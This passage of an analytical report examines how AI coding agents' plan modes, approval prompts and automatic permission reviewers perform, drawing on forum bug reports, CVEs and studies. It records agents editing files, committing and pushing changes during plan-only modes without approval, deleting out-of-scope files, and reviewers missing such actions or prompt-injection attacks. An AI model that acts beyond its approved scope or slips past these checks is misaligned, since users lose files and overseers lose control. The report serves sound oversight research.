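Some failures may have come from Cursor's software rather than from the model misreading its instructions. In the case with about 50 new files, the conversation included a message the user had not written, telling the agent to "Implement the plan as specified". Another user quotes the same message in *AI implementing plans without acceptance*. The identical wording suggests that Cursor's software generated it. If so, the model was following what looked like a direct order from the user.

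*I can't believe this bug is back again*, an April 2026 report on version 3.0.16 and Opus 4.6, also suggests a fault in the harness. The agent asked to switch to Agent mode and received a reply that the user had rejected the switch. The next system message said that Agent mode was on. The user stepped in before any files changed. Staff thought that the rejection and the mode change had reached the system in the wrong order. Blocking writes during planning would not have helped here, because the harness treated planning as over.

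It is unclear whether or when Cursor fixed these problems. Staff eventually told both Pineiro and Baumgarten that a recent update had fixed theirs, but gave no version number. Staff had earlier been unable to reproduce Baumgarten's problem. In the thread on version 3.0.16, staff said they were still tracking this type of bug and had no timeline for a fix. Without version numbers, users cannot tell whether the fixes came before the 3.0.16 report and were incomplete, or came after it.

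### Copilot CLI and Antigravity

GitHub's Copilot CLI also appears to have relied on instructions to enforce plan mode. In *Agent Ignored PLAN Mode and Implemented Without User Approval*, armaansood reported that version 0.0.397 edited three files during planning, then committed and pushed the changes. The report quotes the agent's instructions, which told it not to start implementing unless the user explicitly asked. The report shows no reply from GitHub.

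Another user asked version 0.0.411 to analyse a logging problem and explain what needed doing. The agent found a real bug and fixed it without asking, and the change reached the project's main branch before the user noticed.

An incident reported in version 0.0.416, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, is harder to count as a failure. The agent presented a plan, the user told it to implement the feature, and it did so while still in plan mode. The user expected the agent to suggest leaving plan mode first, as its instructions required, but most people would read the user's reply as approval.

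*Planning-Mode outbreak* reports that the agent in Google's Antigravity twice began carrying out a plan the user was still refining, at least once with Gemini Pro. *Plan Mode keeps executing without planning* describes similar behavior in a conversation that already contained an older plan. Neither user gives a product version. The older plan may help explain the behavior, because armaansood also had a plan left over from earlier work and suspected that the agent had mistaken the new request for a continuation.

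### How often does it happen?

Reports from different people using several products and models, along with repeated confirmation from Cursor staff, establish that agents have made changes in plan-only modes. But the reports don't include how many planning sessions went well, so we can't use them to estimate, even roughly, how often these modes fail.

Users' estimates of how often the failure happens don't help much. Matveenko wrote that it happened "rarely", while the user in the 8 December case wrote that it seemed to happen in every session. People whose agents make no changes in plan mode have no reason to post, and a few frustrated users can account for many of the threads. When staff counted one December report as the third in two days, they were replying to someone who had already posted earlier that day.

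Cursor could estimate the rate better by counting how often agents called an editing tool during planning. Staff said in the April thread that engineers can use a request ID to see which tools the agent ran and in what order, unless the user has turned on Privacy Mode. Staff did not give a count in their replies.

### Planning as a way to organise work

Some developers see plan mode as a way to work faster or get better code, rather than as a safety feature. When Cursor launched its version, Smith described it as a set of tools for writing and revising plans, and said it had significantly improved the resulting code. A user in *Boosting Productivity with Cursor's New "Plan" Mode* credited it with at least doubling their efficiency, because they no longer had to write such detailed instructions. A plan can be useful for these purposes even if the agent occasionally starts work too soon.

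Ronacher goes further and doubts that planning needs a separate mode. He asks the agent to write a plan in an ordinary file, answers its questions and edits the file until he is satisfied. He concludes that, apart from the approval screen at the end, plan mode is mostly a prompt he could write himself. He is also used to giving agents full permissions, so a mode that failed to block edits would matter little to him.

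It would do more harm to someone who turned the mode on because they didn't trust the agent with their files. Vendors also encourage that use. Replit's *Plan Mode*, for instance, offers planning "without changing your app's code or data". Blocking writes would give these users what they expect and not stop anyone else from using the mode to organise their work. But a badly designed block can get in the way. Ronacher avoided Claude Code's plan mode at first because it kept asking for approval, and Salesforce had to loosen its mode so the agent could look things up while planning.

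One commenter in the Antigravity thread calls "Planning" a misnomer. They say the setting only makes the agent think harder before it responds, and that the agent "is designed to take action". They suggest telling the agent to reply without making changes, or adding a rule to that effect. Either way, the user still relies on the model to follow an instruction.

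## Do approval prompts let users stop dangerous actions?

An approval prompt can stop a dangerous action only if it appears when the vendor says it will and the user considers the request before answering. Users and security researchers have documented prompts that failed to appear in Cursor and Claude Code. Even when a prompt appears, it may not help much. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 testers each saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and 910 approved it.

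### When the prompt does not appear

Cursor lets users write hooks, scripts that run before a tool call and return "allow", "ask" or "deny". An "ask" should make Cursor show an approval prompt. In *Hook ASK output not stopping agent*, a user of version 2.3.37, from January 2026, describes a hook meant to ask for confirmation before any database command that might change or delete data. Cursor's log showed that the hook had returned "ask", but the command ran anyway. The same set-up had worked in earlier versions, and Cursor staff said the problem looked like a regression, a working feature broken by an update.

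Another user found that version 2.4.21 ran a file deletion without asking, although a "deny" from the same hook still blocked it. Someone reported the same failure as late as version 2.6.11. The bug probably affected a small share of Cursor's users, since few people write hooks, but those users had made an extra effort to be asked for approval.

Settings can also conflict. According to *beforeShellExecution hook permissions (allow/ask) ignored*, Cursor ran any command on the user's list of pre-approved commands even if a hook returned "ask". Anthropic says Claude Code gives prompts priority over pre-approval, checking deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, and then allow rules.

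Vendors and users sometimes disagree about what a setting means. In *Ask Mode ignores Auto-Run Allowlist approval for shell commands*, Philipp_Nolte reports on Cursor version 3.5.33, from May 2026. Cursor had just retired its "Ask Every Time" setting, so he left the list of pre-approved commands empty, expecting a prompt before every command. In Ask mode, a harmless command that listed changed files still ran without a prompt, though with read-only access. Staff first replied that the list governs only what can run outside the sandbox. After Philipp_Nolte pointed out that he had chosen the option without a sandbox, they conceded that the new settings had probably been designed without considering Ask mode, and filed an issue.

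The best-documented cases in Claude Code are security flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and two public database entries, GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026), describe errors that could let an untrusted command run without the confirmation prompt if hostile text had reached the agent. Anthropic fixed all three and delivered at least the last two fixes through automatic updates. It published the flaws, credited the people who found them and named the fixes, as a vendor does for a security boundary, while the Cursor users got a forum thread with no date for a repair.

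Google's Antigravity has had the opposite problem. Users in *[Bug] Antigravity still ask permission even command is already on allowed list* complained that it asked permission for commands they had already allowed, and a reply from Google confirmed the behaviour. Unnecessary prompts do no direct damage, but one user said they made the product "almost unusable", and users who feel that way have a good reason to turn prompts off.

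### What a 97% approval rate shows

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August it put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users were approving by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it.

Suppose one prompt in a thousand is for a dangerous command. The table shows four imaginary reviewers who each answer the same thousand prompts.

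| Reviewer | Prompts approved | What happens to the dangerous command |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the dangerous command | 99.9% | Blocked |
| Approves everything unread | 100% | Runs |
| Rejects 30 harmless commands, for example because they seem pointless | 97% | Runs |
| Rejects 29 harmless commands and the dangerous one | 97% | Blocked |

Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, and a perfect reviewer would approve more. Two reviewers could both approve 97%, with one blocking the dangerous commands and the other letting them through. Anthropic would need to know which commands users rejected to learn anything about safety from the approval rate.

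OpenAI's figures support the same point. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's automatic reviewer, whose decisions aren't affected by boredom, approved about 99% of the requests that reached it. They did not publish an approval rate for people.

Anthropic also compares the 3% of prompts that users reject with the 39% of plans they reject. The comparison shows that users are willing to say no, but even an attentive user would reject far fewer commands than plans. A plan gives users much more to disagree with, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for a better draft, whereas a command is usually a small step in work the user already requested.

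### Prompts that users have turned off

Users' settings are better evidence of how they feel about prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, before auto mode became the default, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything, including delete tests/legacy.

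Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. Nearly half of active users had given up most of the protection that prompts offer if the figures cover all active users, and about a quarter had if they cover only those who wrote a rule.

OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found "a sizable minority" who let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One configuration file pre-approved starting another copy of Codex with its checks off.

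When a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the choice applies permanently to that command in that project. A similar choice for file edits lasts only until the session ends. Anthropic found that 62% of users had made that choice for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permissions. As many as 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and lists failed user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those 105, the action ran under automatic approval, so there was no prompt for the user to read. This is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions with the same settings went well.

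### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's experiment is more informative than its usage figures because the right answer to the prompt was known. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

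The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode judged the same commands and blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed. The remaining cells of this table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
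| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Putting the testers behind auto mode as a second check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. This is perhaps surprising, since people can understand the situation differently from an automatic reviewer and might be expected to catch what it misses.

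Testers were also less likely to reject a dangerous command later in a session. Each tester saw only one. About 17% of those who saw it early rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is an obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

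The experiment's biggest weakness is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Approving a destructive command in a throwaway environment is not obviously a mistake, especially for someone paid to finish a coding task. A developer with their own work on the disk would probably read the prompts more closely. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and many real users answer far more than 50 prompts.

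Anthropic also has an interest in this result, which it published on 7 August 2026 in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The company did not name the vendor, the version of Claude Code or the commands, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. "Clearly dangerous" commands may also be the ones an automatic reviewer recognises most easily. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false-block rate for these sessions.

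I don't expect these problems to reverse the result, because ordinary users would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match auto mode on these commands.

 

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer not involved in the study, found this result easy to believe and wrote on his blog, "Confirmation fatigue is real". His doubts were about Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, for which he wanted more independent confirmation.

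### People do better when prompts are few and clear

An experiment run without funding from an employer or institution gave a much higher figure. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry in August 2026 to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

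Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, so a lack of stakes can't fully explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. Other differences between the experiments probably matter more. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts and should have refused more than a third of them. Each prompt described the action in plain language, and judging the prompts was the participants' only task. A developer gets a stream of mostly harmless commands while working on something else.

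The actions were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and some were arguably welcome. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only about a fifth let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Even under these favourable conditions, about 40% of the out-of-scope actions went ahead.

### Habituation

People respond less to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. The problem predates AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them, and that repeated security warnings lost their effect.

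The best long-run data on agents come from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) over seven months in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of these requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

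This looks like habituation, but the agents were also updated during those months, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, so reviewers may have been right to approve more of it. A pull request can also wait for hours, whereas a permission prompt holds up the agent until someone answers.

Developers report similar behavior. In a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, only 47.7% said they read agents' permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so they may still scrutinize a deletion even if they pay little attention to requests overall. However, Anthropic's testers did approve dangerous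 commands, and people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

Knowing the risks does not seem to make developers review agent actions more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. Among those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, the share was 70%, compared with 43% among those who did not. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to account for because heavy users might both hear about more problems and get more tired of prompts.

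### When attention is not enough

A careful user can still approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a script may look routine even though the script deletes files.

The prompt for tests/legacy has the same flaw, because it would not include any reference to the release tests. To find out that those tests depend on the folder, the user would have to stop and search the project, which is the kind of work they had handed to the agent.

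Even users who investigate may check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, then concluded that the work was fine. The study covered finished work, not permission prompts, but someone deciding on tests/legacy could make the same mistake by running quick tests that leave out the release tests.

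Better prompts might therefore help more than warnings to be careful. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show the changes to a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. That is only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to read diffs. Still, a deletion prompt that listed the files that depend on the folder would give the user information to base the decision on.

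### What a prompt enforces

When an approval prompt works, the harness enforces a pause until the user answers. This gives an attentive user the chance to stop an action that no written rule anticipated, but the harness cannot ensure that the user judges the action well.

Vendors mostly avoid promising that approval prompts will stop dangerous actions. Anthropic and OpenAI promise that their software will ask before certain actions, but not that the user will answer correctly.

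Showing that prompts keep users in control would require evidence of how users respond to them, and users' own impressions are not a good substitute. Some participants in Yan's study set standing rules in advance instead of approving every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. They felt about as much in control as participants in the other groups, who had blocked more.

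## Do automatic reviewers block the actions they are meant to block?

Automatic reviewers catch most dangerous actions in their vendors' own tests, but they miss more than half of out-of-scope actions when the user's request is vague. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode had missed 17% of a small set of real out-of-scope actions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tested three products on deliberately vague tasks, and their reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. Much of the difference from Anthropic's result is probably because the vague requests left out the rules the reviewers needed.

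### How auto mode reviews an action

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts each tool call into one of three tiers before running it. Anthropic described them in its March engineering post.

| Tier | Tool calls | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and calls that the user's allow rules cover | Run without review |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project | Run without review |
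| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere | The reviewer decides |

Auto mode ignores some of the user's allow rules, such as one that lets any Python program run, because they would let the most dangerous commands run without review. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

Anthropic leaves the second tier unreviewed because users can inspect and undo edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of a project's files. That makes sense for ordinary source code, but less so for a file that another system acts on as soon as it changes.

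Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs before choosing a reviewer that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The reviewer caught fewer out-of-scope actions when it also received the agent's explanations and the tools' output. It caught the most when it received only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that the user had clearly requested.

With the output hidden, the reviewer can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't distinguish an ID the agent found in a list from one it made up.

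The reviewer compares the call with more than twenty block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. The block rules cover actions such as destroying data, leaking it, disabling security logs and interfering with other people's work. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the closest name. The reviewer should block this, because the job might belong to someone else.

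The reviewer works in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Calls that it allows run immediately. The second stage reasons about the calls that the first would block and can allow them. It can therefore undo wrongful blocks, but it cannot catch a dangerous action that the first stage missed.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if no user is present. Because the agent can continue after a block, a wrongful one usually adds only one extra attempt. But the agent can also try variations on a dangerous action, and the reviewer has to catch each one.

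Auto mode reviews a task before handing it to a sub-agent, because a reviewer watching the sub-agent would mistake the main agent's instructions for a user's request. It reviews the sub-agent's actions again when the sub-agent finishes, but by then it can only add a warning. A separate filter scans tool output for prompt injection and warns the agent about suspicious text.

By August, Anthropic had started giving the reviewer information about whether a code repository was public or private and whether a command might discard unsaved work. Anthropic had also added a category of actions that the reviewer should block even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets outside the user's environment.

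### How Codex and Qwen Code differ

Codex's Auto-review examines only requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits, but it has more evidence. According to OpenAI, it sees tool output and the agent's visible messages, and it can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews of the same turn. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but Auto-review also checks the retry and can deny it again.

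The reviewer in Qwen Code, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is closer to Claude Code's. Yang and colleagues report that it, too, has two stages and reads the user's messages and the tool calls but not the tools' output.

### The vendors' own tests

Anthropic tested the March version of its reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
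|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Wrongful blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real out-of-scope actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most important figure here and also the least precise. The reviewer missed about nine of 52 dangerous actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

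The interval also assumes that the 52 actions were typical. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out anything that nobody noticed. Automatic reviewers may also be more likely to miss those unnoticed actions, which would make the real miss rate higher.

The test on data leaks was much larger, but Anthropic generated the leaks artificially. Many included disguises that an agent making an honest mistake would have no reason to use, and real leaks may involve ambiguities that the synthetic ones lacked.

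Anthropic called 17% "the honest number" and wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Its engineers had tried to reduce the misses by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix they found outweighed the benefits.

OpenAI's results look similar. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review in April 2026, when it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It denied 90.3% of synthetic out-of-scope cases and approved nearly all real requests. It also stopped 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack, but only 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the cases it missed weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

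### What happens when the request is ambiguous

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich published *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which they call the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 tasks in which a user asks an agent to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or remove old code branches. The tasks vary in how clearly the user names the target, how many things the request could cover, and whether a mistake would affect a shared system. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the system also contains similar jobs that the agent should leave alone.

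Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the tasks in auto mode and attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were out of scope.

| Actions counted | Out of scope | Missed | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that the reviewer saw | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

The 81.0% reflects the protection a user would have had in these tasks, while the 70.3% reflects how well the reviewer judged the actions it saw. Anthropic had documented the gap in coverage for the file edits. These edits may be less common in real work, because the agent sometimes edited files only because the command it expected was missing.

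Ji and colleagues used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus, to label the actions. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result.

The reviewer seems to have responded more to how alarming an action looked than to whether the user had allowed it. When the task involved production systems, it blocked more actions whether or not the user had allowed them, so its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7% but its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% with permission checks bypassed.

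Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's 17% to different workloads, not to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, while their tasks deliberately place permitted and forbidden targets side by side. This explanation is fair, but it doesn't tell users which figure to expect. Users will rarely face ambiguity about which targets are permitted when they ask an agent to fix a named file in their own project, but they will often face it when they ask an agent to tidy up a shared server. Anthropic's list of incidents includes a similar request, from a user who asked Claude to "clean up old branches".

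### Three products on the same tasks

Yang and other university researchers ran the same 128 tasks in three newer products, Claude Code 2.1.311, Codex 0.164.0 and Qwen Code 0.26.1. They labelled the actions with a program instead of a model.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
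| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The reviewers also blocked permitted actions, which makes these results look worse. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions, but it also blocked 37% of permitted ones. The reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code blocked permitted actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the test gives no good evidence that any of the reviewers could distinguish out-of-scope actions from permitted ones.

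These miss rates are not a reliable way to rank the products. Claude Code's 54% is based on only 24 actions, so the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 72%. Its reviewer was also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions two more times, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the second. Each reviewer judged the actions of its own product's agent, so some may have had harder cases than others.

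Yang and colleagues also made Codex request approval for changes inside the sandbox, which it would normally make without review. The 93% therefore describes the judgement of Codex's reviewer, but not how often a typical Codex user would be protected.

The outcome also depends on how often an agent goes out of scope in the first place. Claude Code finished 13 of the 128 tasks with an out-of-scope change, compared with 24 for Qwen Code and 54 for Codex. Claude Code's users would have been better off in this test even with equally good reviewers for all three agents.

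### Most of the rules were missing

Yang and colleagues then looked at why the reviewers had approved so much and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

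Yang and colleagues tested whether the missing rules were the cause by adding a sentence to each request stating whose files, which environment and which part of the system the agent could touch. They then resubmitted the recorded actions without running them.

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, rules added | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
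| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rates for the original requests differ slightly from the earlier ones because the reviewers made new decisions. Codex has a range of rates because Yang and colleagues ran that comparison twice.

Both kinds of error fell. Just making a reviewer stricter or more lenient usually reduces one kind and increases the other, so the improvement must have come from the added information.

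More capable reviewers did not have the same effect. With a stronger model from the same vendor, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. As a result, wrongful blocks also rose, from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

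The added rules also changed the agents' own behaviour. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the rules in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. Claude Code reached the correct final result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. Qwen Code improved less, from 21% to 49%, partly because it kept trying to write to memory files and was refused.

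Written rules are only advisory, but in these tasks they left no out-of-scope actions for the reviewers to block. The result is unlikely to be as clean in practice, because Yang and colleagues took complete and correct rules from the answer key, and real users will forget some. In the KPMG pilot described earlier, the agent also had written limits and still made 22 stray edits. These tasks also didn't include attempts to turn the agent against its instructions. Yang and colleagues ran 244 separate prompt-injection cases, but none led to an out-of-scope action that could test the reviewers.

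### Did enforcement fail, or specification?

A reviewer can't enforce a rule it was never given. If the user didn't say that a colleague's files were off limits and the reviewer lets the agent delete them, the fault seems to lie in the specification, meaning the user's statement of what the agent may do, rather than in the reviewer.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 2,208 versions of routine infrastructure tasks, with approval prompts turned off. The agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, depending on the product and model. Uncertainty about the target was the main reason they changed the wrong thing. An automatic reviewer that receives the same vague request also has to guess the target.

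The two studies of the 128 tasks disagree about how vague the requests were. Ji and colleagues say their answer key mechanically applies limits that the user stated, while Yang and colleagues found that most of the relevant limits were missing. The tasks give some support to both views. A user who asks to cancel "my stale job" has indicated whose job it is, but some versions of the task drop the word "my" and the answer key still allows only the user's own jobs.

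However, the vendors promised to do more than apply users' written rules. Anthropic tells its reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised, and its "cancel my job" example is almost identical to some of these tasks. By that standard, the reviewer should have blocked many of the actions even without a stated rule. A user who had read Anthropic's description could reasonably say that the reviewer failed to enforce it.

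A reviewer strict enough to do this would also stop much permitted work, because it can't always distinguish a command that cancels the user's job from one that cancels a colleague's. It could ask the user which jobs they meant, as Yang and colleagues recommend when the scope is unclear. But they didn't measure how often this would interrupt people, and automatic reviewers are meant to avoid frequent interruptions.

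Some misses remained after the rules were made explicit, and these are easier to blame on the reviewer. In the second Codex run with added rules, the reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. OpenAI may intend this, since its *Running Codex safely* describes Auto-review as keeping routine work moving while stopping higher-risk actions. But a user who had written "delete only my files" would expect the reviewer to enforce that rule for small deletions too.

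A reviewer may also have the rule but lack the facts to apply it. If the user says "cancel only my jobs" and the agent's command contains just a job number, the owner's name may appear only in the output of an earlier search. Yang and colleagues tested this on nine models, using the same procedure for each. The models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they were given the rule but not the output, and 4% when they were given both.

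Anthropic hides that output to keep hostile text away from the reviewer, so showing it would bring back that risk. It also would not have helped much with the original requests, because the models missed 58% of all out-of-scope actions without the output and 62% with it. The output was useful only when the models also had the rule. Auto mode's reviewer would have lacked both when judging the deletion of tests/legacy, because the user never said to keep folders that the release tests load, and the reviewer wouldn't have seen which folders those are.

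The same shell command can also do different things in different projects, so a reviewer that reads only the command's text can't always tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Wu and colleagues, at Singapore Management University, built a reviewer that runs a command in a restricted environment, checks what changed, and then keeps or reverses the changes. They compared it with auto mode on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool could damage files that the user hadn't asked it to touch. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode and 6.9% with their reviewer. Their reviewer also wrongly blocked 2% of matching harmless tasks.

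The researchers tested their own reviewer on tasks they wrote to expose this weakness. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the 62.7% does not measure the product that Anthropic sells. But both reviewers used the same models, so the difference probably came from seeing the command's effects. The gap was much smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, where less of the harm was hidden in this way. There, 10.0% of tasks ended in harm with their reviewer, compared with 14.8% with auto mode.

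### Anthropic's case for the new default

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it published its own analysis of real sessions from May and June 2026 alongside the experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm in each session was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

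These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates. It also didn't assign users to a mode at random, and people who chose auto mode before it became the default may have differed from other users in experience or type of work.

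The second result came from a two-week pilot by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Anthropic doesn't say who paid for the pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo retested it with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

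Across the old and new attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% is slightly too low because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, but the results on the unseen attacks suggest a similar improvement. If the reviewer had initially missed 12% of those, halving its misses and adding 2% of the 88% it had caught would give a miss rate of just under 8%. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so, as Anthropic warns, the 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use.

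Anthropic's boldest result concerned prompt injection. In the test that Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run, each set-up faced 72 attack scenarios ten times.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

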